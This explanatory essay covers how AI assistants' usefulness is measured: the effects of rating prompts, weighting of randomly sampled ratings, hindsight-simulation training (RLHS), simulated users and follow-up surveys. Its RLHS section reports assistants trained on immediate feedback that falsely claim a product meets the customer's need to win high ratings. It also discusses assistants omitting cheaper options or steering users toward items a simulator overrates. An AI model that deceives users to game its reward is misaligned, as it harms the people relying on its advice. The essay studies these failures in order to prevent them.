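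Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, included a group that never reported its feelings. They had 112 people count backwards in steps of seven or thirteen. An evaluator criticised some of them in an annoyed, incompetent manner to provoke anger, and others in a warm manner to provoke shame. The rest worked alone at a computer and received no criticism. Before and after the task, half the participants answered 24 questions about their feelings and their situation. The other half answered 24 questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam. The questions interrupted everyone equally, so any difference between the halves must come from their content.

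Among the angry participants, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose only a fifth as much in those who had reported their feelings as in those who had not. Blood vessels also tightened in those who had reported their feelings, while the others' relaxed. Reporting made no such difference to people in the shame condition or to those who worked alone. Each of the six groups had fewer than 20 people, and answering 24 questions is much more involved than giving a thumbs-up, so the size of the effect is not a guide to what a rating button does. Still, the effect came from the cleanest of these comparisons, and it appeared in people who were annoyed with whoever was giving them feedback, a state familiar to users of assistants.

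These studies give little reason to worry that an occasional short question will change a conversation much. They give more reason to worry about frequent questions, questions about feelings put to someone who is upset, and comparisons between early and late scores. Allmeta notes that reactivity usually fades after a day or two, and recommends treating the first data points with caution. A developer could do that with people who use an assistant every day, but a newcomer's ten-minute conversation ends well before reactivity would fade.

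### How assistants ask

Some products put a rating scale beside every answer, such as the five stars students see in the Ask ME course assistant (*Bridging LMS and generative AI*, 2025). These controls don't interrupt anyone, but most people ignore them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response, rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks.

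Other products ask users directly for ratings. In InDebted's *Giving feedback*, a guide to an assistant used at work, a box occasionally appears under an answer and asks how helpful it was, from 1 to 5. Users who choose "Not now" are asked again later. According to Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating*, that company's chatbot asks for a rating after its second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, or when the user closes the chat. Ratings collected after the second message cover only the start of the conversation, so a chatbot that starts well and then loses track of the conversation would still score well on them.

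The session survey in Claude Code appears at random. brewpirate's *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial guide to the program's settings, lists one for the probability that the survey will appear in an eligible session, and gives 0.05 as an example. Anthropic also records "Dismiss" as a response, which is useful because counting refusals shows how many people the ratings leave out.

### What an interruption costs

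The time people take to answer is easy to measure. In the weight-loss study, half of the random surveys took 20 seconds or less. A Cider Chat conversation averages 5.7 turns, so a 20-second survey after every answer would add nearly two minutes. A single tap would add a few seconds.

The larger problem is that rating prompts interrupt what the person is doing. Chen and colleagues told participants to stop any activity when a prompt arrived, if they safely could, and answer 17 questions, which took about four minutes. On average, participants rated the disruption at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly better than neutral. But ten of the 30 said they had missed prompts because they were in the middle of something they couldn't interrupt, and six because they preferred not to be disturbed. Those prompts came hours apart, during ordinary life. A programmer tracing a fault has a half-formed idea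 of where it lies, and a question about satisfaction draws attention away from that idea. *Disable "How is Claude doing this session" feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a blog post, complains mildly that the survey appears "mid-flow" and explains how to switch it off.

Waiting for a natural pause, such as just after the code has run, would reduce the disruption. But people probably feel differently when the code has just run than when they are still looking for the fault. Where possible, a developer should therefore keep some chance of asking at every turn, even if it is much lower in the middle of a task.

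A rating box may only take up the television shopper's time. But asking the person writing to a sister after a quarrel "How are you feeling?" could change how they feel, as it seems to have done for the angry participants in the arithmetic experiment. "Was this answer helpful?" is probably safer because it directs attention to the draft, but it yields less information about the user's experience.

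### Do turn ratings add up?

When users rate a turn, they usually judge the answer rather than report how they feel. A user upset about losing their savings can still give five stars to a clear explanation of why the money is gone. Turns also differ in length, so an average over turns gives ten seconds of reading the same weight as ten minutes of frustrated work. Turn ratings are therefore a rough substitute for experienced value, even when users answer candidly.

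Ratings of individual turns may not add up to the user's overall judgement. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, argue that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, and that a score for the whole conversation can hide which turns those were. Suppose a user rates ten turns about televisions, giving nine of them a 5 and the tenth a 1 after discovering that the recommended set lacks 8K. The average is 4.6, but the user may well think the conversation was a waste of time. Plain averages did well in the pooled research on peaks and endings, but besides being unpleasant, a wrong recommendation removes the value of the good answers that led up to it.

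A developer can therefore use turn ratings to find which answer went wrong, and the closing rating to see how much it mattered to the user. With both from the same conversations, the developer could also check whether the average, worst or last turn rating best predicts the closing one.

People also use the rating scale differently. Wang and colleagues tested how well automatic judges could reproduce the 1-to-5 ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 turns while planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant. The best judge with no information about the user reached a correlation of 0.21 with the user's own scores. A judge that also had a summary of how the same person had rated other conversations, and why, reached 0.36. Simply reusing a score from the person's history gave 0.33. Much of the predictable variation in turn ratings therefore seems to depend on the rater. If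 version A of an assistant happens to get more generous raters, it will look better than version B, so developers should assign users to versions at random or compare ratings within the same user.

### A health coach whose ratings fell

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025), seven students gave an AI health coach their Apple Health data and talked to it over several days, typically for more than an hour and more than 30 messages. They could rate each response from one to five stars, and they rated 280 of 350 turns. The average rating was 4.36 in turns 1 to 5 and 4.12 from turn 15 onwards.

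Ozolcer and Bae describe this as a decline in the coach's performance, and they may be right. Long conversations are hard for language models, and the students may have asked their easier questions first. The coach's tool use and waiting time explain little of the drop, though. Answers that used a tool, such as web search, averaged 4.02 and the others 4.38. From turn 15 onwards, only 26% of turns used a tool, so the average would be about 4.29 if only tool use mattered. Even if no early turn had used a tool, the change in tool use would account for a drop of only 0.1. Answers that took over 30 seconds scored 0.27 lower than those that took under 10, but the average wait peaked at 25 seconds in turns 6 to 10 and was shorter by the end.

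Students may have tired after an hour of giving star ratings. Consecutive ratings were only weakly correlated (0.10), which is evidence against students simply repeating their last score. But it doesn't rule out that they kept paying attention and became harder to please.

Which turns the students rated could have affected the measured drop. They left 20% of turns unrated, and a model could partly predict which ones from the turns' features, so the missing ratings were not random. If the unrated share was the same early and late, the unrated late answers would have to have been almost a full point better than the unrated early ones to cancel the 0.24-point drop (0.8 × 0.24 ÷ 0.2 = 0.96), which seems unlikely.

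The second kind of selection is more worrying. The average session had about 15 turns, so many sessions ended before turn 15 and contributed nothing to the later figure. Students with less confidence in their abilities tended to have longer conversations and give lower ratings, averaging 3.9 against 4.3 for the others. If early ratings came equally from both groups and late ones only from the less confident, the average would fall by 0.2 even if neither the coach nor anybody's mood changed. However, a separate analysis attributed only 1.6% of the variation in ratings to differences between users. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only seven people.

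The drop in ratings from early to late turns could also be due to chance. The 23 sessions had at most 115 early turns, and the students would have rated about 92 of them. If they rated as many late turns, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.26, which is larger than the drop.

Two changes to the design would settle most of this. The first is to compare early and late turns within the same conversations, which would remove the effect of who stays to turn 15. The second is to have some users rate only one turn each, chosen at random. If their ratings of late turns were also low, fatigue with rating could not be the reason, because these users would not have been asked to rate any earlier turns.

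### Asking a few people at random

A developer can build on that second idea by giving each answer a small chance, say 3%, of being followed by a one-tap question, and by asking at most once per conversation. Users can't predict when the question will appear, they won't be worn out by repeated questions in one conversation, and no earlier question in it can have influenced their rating.

If 3% of turns included a question, a Cider Chat conversation of average length would have about a 16% chance of containing one. The 36,000 turns in that study would have produced roughly a thousand questions. Even if only one user in five had answered, the developer would have had about as many ratings as the buttons collected, and they would have come from randomly chosen turns.

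The probability need not be the same everywhere. A developer may want more ratings from rare but important turns, such as those where the user has just complained of a mistake. Oversampling those turns distorts the average, and weighting corrects it. Each rating counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected, so a rating from a turn with a 2% chance stands for 50 turns, and one from a turn with a 10% chance stands for 10. If *r* is a rating and *p* the probability of asking for it, the weighted average is

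Σ(*r*/*p*) ÷ Σ(1/*p*).

Suppose an assistant produces 100,000 answers in a day, and for now that everyone replies.

| | Ordinary turns | Turns after a complaint | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a question | 2% | 10% | |
| Ratings collected | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Average rating | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.76 unweighted |
| Weight of each rating | 50 | 10 | |
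| Turns they stand for | 90,000 | 10,000 | 4.22 weighted |

The unweighted average is nearly half a point too low because complaints make up 36% of the ratings but only 10% of the turns. The developer would have got the weighted average of 4.22 by asking for a rating after every answer, if asking changed nothing.

The limit of one question per conversation also affects the weights, because a question can appear at turn 20 only if none appeared in the previous 19 turns. If each of those turns has a constant 3% chance, the probability of a question at turn *k* is 0.03 × 0.97^(*k*−1), which gives a weight of 33 at the first turn and 59 at the twentieth. Without this adjustment, late turns would count for too little, which matters when the aim is to find out whether conversations deteriorate. The software should store the probability with every rating, since reconstructing it later is error-prone.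 It is best to avoid very small probabilities, because a single rating with a chance of 1 in 1,000 would count as much as 20 ordinary ones in the table.

These weights produce an average over turns, so a 40-turn conversation counts 40 times as much as a one-turn conversation. To average over conversations instead, a developer would also need to divide each weight by the number of turns in the conversation.

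When some people decline, the chance of collecting a rating is the chance of asking multiplied by the chance of a reply. If half of users reply on ordinary turns and 80% do after a complaint, the weights become 100 and 12.5, and the average is still 4.22. The original weights would give 4.13. Ozolcer and Bae made a similar correction, using a model to estimate how likely each turn was to receive a rating. This works only to the extent that the model accounts for why people don't reply. If satisfied users ignore the rating box on ordinary turns and irritated users fill it in, weighting by type of turn will not correct the resulting bias.

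Random rating prompts also make reactivity easier to test. Because chance alone decides which eligible turns get a question, the developer can compare what users do after a question with what they do after eligible turns without one. This is a stronger test than comparing the same person before and after a question, because conversations change as they go on even when no one is asked to rate them.

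To detect slower effects, the developer should also assign some users at random to receive no questions during conversations for a month or more. The developer should compare the two groups on measures available for both, such as how often people abandon a task, how long conversations last and whether the work succeeds. The comparison should include everyone in the prompted group, even those who dismissed every question, because being interrupted may affect them too. A third group could get an equally brief question about something irrelevant, such as the text size, as Kassam and Mendes did with a question about webcams. If users in that group also abandon more tasks than those who get no questions, the interruption itself is the cause, and rewording the rating question won't help.

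These groups have to be large. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. That means roughly 200 for an effect of 0.28, at the top of the range that Allmeta reports, and about 4,400 for one of 0.06, at the bottom. Few psychology laboratories can recruit two groups of 4,400, but the developer of an assistant with millions of users could do it in a day.

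## What is hindsight simulation, and does it produce better assistants?

A user asked to rate an assistant can't yet know how a purchase will turn out, however well the developer times the prompt. In hindsight simulation, a model simulates the result, and the evaluator uses it to judge the assistant. In the main test so far, Liang and colleagues found that people made better purchases and regretted fewer of them with a shopping assistant trained this way than with one trained on immediate judgements. The test used small models and questions with known answers. If a user wanted help with a message to their sister, the method would depend on a model simulating her reply accurately, and research on simulated people gives some reason to doubt that it can.

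### From a conversation to a training signal

Liang and colleagues released their method in 2025 and published it in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It keeps most of RLHF and changes what the evaluator knows:

1. The user consults the assistant, for example about which of three televisions to buy.
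2. The user decides, and may decide to buy nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator, who has seen both the conversation and the result, judges the service.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgements.

The evaluator can be a person or another model. To generate training data, Liang and colleagues had one large model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer, the world and the evaluator. After visiting two stores, the simulated customer said which chatbot gave better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice. The assistants were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained some with PPO, an optimisation algorithm commonly used with a reward model, and others with direct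 preference optimisation (DPO).

How much the evaluator knows about the result can also vary. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns about the product the customer bought. With oracle hindsight, it has all the information, including what the other products offered.

### Why the simulator should not see the assistant's claims

The foresight value of a piece of advice is the utility that the user expects from it, given what the user believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility that the world model expects. If *s* is the state of the world (for instance, the true resolution of each television) and *U*(*s*) is the utility that follows once the user acts, then

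foresight value = E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs;

hindsight value = E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from the world model's beliefs.

The assistant's words shape the user's beliefs, so training on foresight, the user's expectation of how things will turn out, rewards an assistant for raising false hopes. A developer can keep those words from directly influencing the world model's predictions by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The assistant's words then affect the hindsight value only through what the user does next.

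Suppose a user wants an 8K television and a shop doesn't list a set's resolution. The chance that it is 8K is 20% according to the world model. Buying the set is worth 0.8 to the user if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant says the set is 8K, and the user, now 95% sure, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71. The hindsight value is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.64. If the assistant had admitted that the resolution was unlisted and the user had bought nothing, both values would be 0. Training on hindsight therefore favours the honest answer, whereas training on foresight rewards the assistant for saying the set is 8K.

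Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort anything. This is true of how a claim is worded, since sounding more confident can't change the simulated resolution. The argument is less convincing for recommendations. If the world model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying the set would have a hindsight value of 0.08, and training would favour persuading the user to buy it. An assistant could learn which products the simulator overrates and steer customers towards them.

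The evaluator also reads the conversation, so charm and flattery can still raise the score directly. Hindsight simulation protects only the part of the judgement that depends on predicting what happens after the conversation.

### How far ahead to simulate

Some consequences arrive late, and a simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues work out how much stopping early can matter. They assume that each step into the future counts *γ* times as much as the step before it, with *γ* below 1, and that the reward at any step lies between *r*min and *r*max. When a developer compares two assistants after simulating *N* steps, the steps left out can change the difference in their utility by at most

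*γ*^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) ÷ (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the largest possible difference between two assistants is 10.

| Steps simulated (*N*) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 20 | about 1.09 |
| 50 | about 0.05 |

Ordinary RLHF corresponds to *N* = 0, so in the worst case the evaluator sees almost none of the difference. The error shrinks quickly as *N* grows, at a rate that depends on *γ*. If *γ* is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, getting the error down to 0.05 takes more than 750 steps.

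The same bound limits the error in an evaluator's choices. Suppose one outcome is better than another by 1 in the long run. Under a standard model in which people choose more reliably when the gap is larger, an evaluator who could see everything would choose the better outcome 73% of the time. An evaluator judging after 50 steps would choose it between 72% and 74% of the time, and one judging after 20 steps between 48% and 89%.

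These are worst cases. One step shows most of what matters about a television's resolution, but a quarrel between sisters can have consequences for years. The bound also assumes that every simulated step is accurate. If a simulator's errors build up, simulating 50 steps of a family quarrel could be a worse guide than simulating five.

### Simulated shoppers

In the shopping task, the assistant can see a table of prices and features for three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one firm requirement and wants to pay as little as possible. The customer's decision gets the utility score described earlier, from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

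In one example, a customer required an 8K television. Television A cost $1,860 and had 8K resolution, B cost $1,010 and had no listed resolution, and C cost $1,438 and had 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said B was 8K and the cheapest choice, so the customer bought it and scored −1, assuming an unlisted resolution counts as a failure. The assistant trained with partial hindsight correctly said that A and C were 8K and that C was cheaper. The customer bought C and scored 1,438 ÷ 1,438 = 1. Buying A would have scored 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77.

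Liang and colleagues report these averages for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO:

| Training signal | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, while giving nearly perfect ratings. DPO did less damage, with an average of −0.51. PPO keeps searching for answers that score well, which probably gives it more chances to exploit a misleading signal.

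Utility was only 0.06 lower when the assistant's own model was the simulator (last row), a gap barely larger than the margins of error. This matters because a developer may not have a stronger model to use.

A utility of 0.18 is still modest, because a customer who ignores the assistant and buys nothing scores 0. Part of the reason shows in one failure, where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which A ($950) and B ($770) both had. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said only A had them, and the customer bought it, scoring 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. Partial hindsight shows an evaluator that the customer got adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper machine had them too, so this training can still reward an assistant for leaving things out. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but it needs information about every option the customer turned down.

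Restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern as shopping. Training on shopping alone also affected the assistants' scores on other tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. Here hindsight helped mostly by avoiding the harm done by immediate feedback.

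### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about the products. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

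| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see no difference, since the gap of 0.05 is well within the margin of error (about ±0.28). After people learned the outcome, the gap was 1.06 points. Immediate ratings correlated with utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, which was honest, but not detectably among the others. A thumbs-up may therefore be a better sign of utility when the assistant is truthful than when it is misleading.

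This is the strongest evidence for the method, because people who played no part in the training benefited from it. But the 200 participants were divided among ten shopping scenarios and saw answers the assistants had written in advance, so the study tested a small set of answers on many people. Nobody spent their own money or needed a television. Participants learned the outcome within a few minutes, whereas a real buyer might take weeks to discover a fault, and anyone following up with real buyers has to account for everything else that happens in between.

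The study also doesn't show how well a simulated evaluator can replace human evaluators in training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority every time. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people disagreed. The check tested only which shop people preferred, not whether the simulated outcomes were realistic.

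In all three kinds of advice, a table of attributes determines whether the customer got what they needed. A developer with such a table could check the assistant's claims against it and skip the simulation. The method would be most valuable where no table exists, but these experiments provide the least evidence about those cases. The models are also a limitation, since Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026. A stronger assistant may make fewer crude false claims, but it may also find subtler ways to please an evaluator.

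### Simulating the rest of the conversation

A related method looks only a few turns ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the problem that a clarifying question looks unhelpful on its own and pays off only after the user has answered it. They therefore have a second model play the user for the next few turns, and score each reply by where the conversation goes. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the assistant's reply, *f* a simulated continuation and *g* the user's goal, the reward is

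E[*R*(*h* + *m* + *f*, given *g*)], averaged over possible continuations *f*.

*R* adds a score for success at the task to a score for engagement, and subtracts a penalty for length.

In one example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave finished code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked what the user wanted. A model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher, because it led to code that worked.

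Wu and colleagues report that the method improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best comparison model. The absolute gains were small; the share of maths problems solved, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The method also made conversations 46% more interactive, as rated by a model, but the training reward included a similar rating of engagement.

The CollabLLM study of 201 people is better evidence. Participants spent at least eight turns writing a document with one of three assistants, and those with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those with the original model. However, on a separate test of questions that were already clear, the trained model asked for clarification about 28% of the time, compared with 10% before training. One participant in the study also complained that the assistant had asked for information it already had.

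CollabLLM's simulated conversations are easier to test than a simulated purchase because developers have records of how real conversations continue. But they also stop sooner. If a user wants help writing a message to their sister, a few extra turns can show that the user wanted a warmer tone, but not what happens when the sister reads it.

### Do simulated people react like real ones?

Both methods rely on a model to simulate a person, and Wu and colleagues simply told theirs to behave like a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether that is good enough. They trained copies of the same small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to act as a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages to chatbots. Then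 283 people wrote documents with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

The assistant that practised with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6% of comparisons (margin of error ±4.2). The assistant that practised with the simulator trained on real users won 58.1% (±3.8).

This difference barely appeared in tests with the role-playing model as the user, where the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the simulator trained on real users, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A good result against the simulator used in training is therefore weak evidence, and a developer should at least test the assistant with a different one.

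These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, where practice with a role-playing user did help real people. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, so neither directly tests the other. The conflict may also come partly from having people choose the better reply at every turn, an immediate judgement that could undervalue a question that only becomes useful later.

Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as models get better at predicting the world. That is plausible for facts about products. For human reactions, Suh and colleagues found that the improvement depends on how the developer builds the simulator. Practice with a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. But when the simulators were trained on real users, increasing their size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant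 from 67.9% to 75.0% on a set of real requests.

Simulated people can also fail by reacting the same way to everything. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing students with a particular misconception were about as likely to change their answer after feedback that missed the misconception as after feedback that addressed it. Models that could already solve the problem tended to switch to the right answer whatever the feedback. A developer who compared two tutors using such students would conclude that both were excellent. Similarly, training with a simulated sister who forgives every message would not teach an assistant to write tactful ones.

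Comparing simulated users with real ones can expose some of these errors. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), several simulators replay a real conversation from a written description of the user. A judge model identifies where the simulated user behaved differently from the real one, and another model revises the description. Developers can do this for users because they have records of their conversations, but they usually have no record of how other people in a user's life write, such as a sister.

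Using real consequences instead of simulated ones avoids the simulator's errors, but it only works if they arrive soon after the action. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes this approach for agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands. After the agent acts, a teacher model sees what happened and reassesses the action piece by piece. Training then moves the agent, which had to act without that knowledge, towards the teacher's assessment.

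### Does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

Even a perfect simulation would show evaluators the outcome, and people who know how something turned out find it hard to judge fairly what someone should have known or done beforehand.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, first published in 1975) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some first read that one of the four had happened. On average, students given no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Across 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they didn't know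 what had happened, the rise was still 9.2 points.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One from 2021 found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 people, but the others, from 2024 and 2025, did not find one. Hindsight bias has appeared in many other experiments over fifty years, so the failed replications cast more doubt on the size of the original effect than on its existence. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it.

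An evaluator with hindsight bias might read that the sister took offence, decide that anyone could have seen it coming, and mark the assistant down. Enough judgements like that could train an assistant to attach a warning to everything.

People also judge a decision by its outcome when they know exactly how likely that outcome was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose heart surgery for a man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision at 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said they should not still showed the bias.

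This finding has held up better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. In one version of the case, where the patient or the physician made the decision, ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 standard deviations between success and failure. In the other version, they differed by 1.1. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

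Oracle hindsight could add another distortion. In an experiment with gambles, Baron and Hershey told people what the rejected option would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the same choice about 5 points lower when the rejected option would have paid more. An evaluator who learns about every product the customer turned down might likewise rate the assistant lower for missing a bargain that nobody could have predicted.

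Baron and Hershey also explain that outcomes are useful evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The shopping task fits that description closely, because the assistant could see the product table and the customer couldn't, so a television that lacks 8K reveals a false claim. The objection is much stronger for the message to the sister, where the assistant never knew how she would react and the result may depend on what sort of day she was having.

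### Averaging over many simulated outcomes

One way to avoid rewarding advice for a single lucky result is to simulate many outcomes and average their values. Suppose the assistant can suggest either sending a blunt message or waiting a day. The blunt message has a 90% chance of improving things slightly, worth 1, and a 10% chance of causing a lasting rift, worth −20. Waiting is worth 0. The blunt message is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so waiting is better.

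An evaluator who sees one simulated outcome for each suggestion prefers the blunt message 90% of the time. If the evaluator sees ten outcomes for each and compares the averages, the blunt message wins only when none of its ten outcomes is a rift, which happens 35% of the time. With twenty outcomes, it wins 12% of the time.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem if each one shows only a single outcome. Liang and colleagues present RLHS as a way to maximise average utility by sampling outcomes repeatedly, but they trained their assistants on choices between pairs of conversations. A reward model trained on such choices learns to favour the suggestion that wins most comparisons, which is the blunt message. This hardly matters for televisions, because their resolution doesn't depend on luck, but it would matter a great deal for advice that carries a small risk of disaster.

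Ordinary rating scales cause a similar problem because their lowest score limits how much a bad outcome can count. If a slight improvement earns 4 out of 5, no change earns 3 and a rift earns 1, the blunt message averages 3.7 and scores higher than waiting. The developer needs a scale that goes low enough to reflect how bad a rift is, or an evaluator who judges the advice by looking at all twenty outcomes together. Seeing them together might also weaken outcome bias, since no single result would stand out as the one that happened, but this would need testing.

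Twenty simulations take roughly twenty times as much compute as one, and they help only if they differ. Suh and colleagues note that role-playing models tend to behave predictably, so twenty runs of one simulator may be little more useful than one. Simulators built on different models would help, and the developer could treat disagreement between them as a sign that the outcome is hard to predict.

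Averaging also does not remove errors that the simulations share. If they put the chance of a rift at 2% when it is really 10%, the blunt message appears to be worth 0.58, and running more simulations makes that figure more precise but not more accurate. To catch the error, the developer would have to ask some users what really happened. Of 100 who had sent such a message, about ten would report a rift, compared with the two that the simulations predicted.

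## What do surveys sent days or weeks later reveal?

A follow-up survey reaches users after they have seen the outcome, such as the television they ordered or a sister's reply, so they don't have to predict it. They can say whether they took the assistant's advice and how things turned out, but they are much worse at judging whether the advice caused the outcome. In a British trial, people who followed an assistant's advice on a personal problem thought better of it weeks later than people who ignored it, but the same was true of people who had only talked about their hobbies. Developers therefore can't learn much from a follow-up score unless they can compare it with the answers of similar people who had a different conversation, or none.

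### When to ask, and what

The best delay depends on when the consequences arrive, which may be the first evening for advice about a television and months later for advice about a quarrel. A later survey captures more of the consequences, but users forget more, fewer reply, and more of what they report has nothing to do with the assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them (37.1%) answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

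The developer also has to choose what to ask. These are examples for the user who wanted help with a message to a sister.

| Subject | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Following the advice | "Did you send the message?" | Users may misremember, or give the answer that sounds better |
| Progress | "Are you two talking again?" | The sister might have called anyway |
| Regret | "Would you send it again?" | The answer depends partly on luck |
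| Well-being | "How satisfied are you with your life?" | One conversation rarely changes the answer |

The period a question covers should match the delay between the conversation and the survey. Two short questionnaires common in this research, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety, normally measure how often symptoms have bothered someone over the past two weeks. A twenty-minute conversation can hardly change a truthful answer given right after it. Two or three weeks later, the same questions mostly cover time after the conversation, so the answers are much more informative.

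### Baselines and control groups

Some people are more satisfied with life than others, whatever assistant they use. Asking the same question before the conversation, as a baseline, lets the developer remove much of this variation. If scores on the two occasions vary equally between people and have a correlation of *ρ*, then

variance of the change = 2(1 − *ρ*) × variance of a single score.

With *ρ* = 0.9, the change has a fifth of the variance of a single score, so the developer needs a fifth as many people for the same precision. With *ρ* below 0.5, subtracting the baseline makes the estimate noisier than ignoring it. Using the baseline as a predictor in a regression avoids that problem, because the remaining variance is 1 − *ρ*² times the original, so it never exceeds the original.

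A baseline shows that people changed, but not why. People often ask for help when things are at their worst, and many would have recovered anyway. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. One month later, distress scores had fallen by an average of 9.84 points among people who had used the chatbot and 7.26 points in the control group. A developer who had surveyed only the chatbot's users would have credited it with the whole improvement, even though the control group improved about three quarters as much. The 2.58-point difference between the groups is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

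A control group can also reveal a benefit that users' scores alone would not show. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to use Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot, or to join a waiting list, and surveyed both groups every two weeks for six weeks. Students using the app scored about the same on flourishing, a broad measure of well-being, at the end as at the start, while scores in the waiting-list group declined. Loneliness fell in both groups, and somewhat faster among students with the app.

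However, students on a waiting list know they have received nothing, and students with the app can guess what the researchers hope to find. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics. Cachia and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that makes Flourish, acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation. That would require an active control group, whose members get something equally engaging without the ingredient being tested.

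### Personal advice against a chat about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025, the institute recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of British adults, for the trial, which had an active control group. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

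The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three variations in GPT-4o's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete or general advice, and whether they included the person's own survey answers. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked about a hobby or interest. A separate model checked every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any it flagged as harmful.

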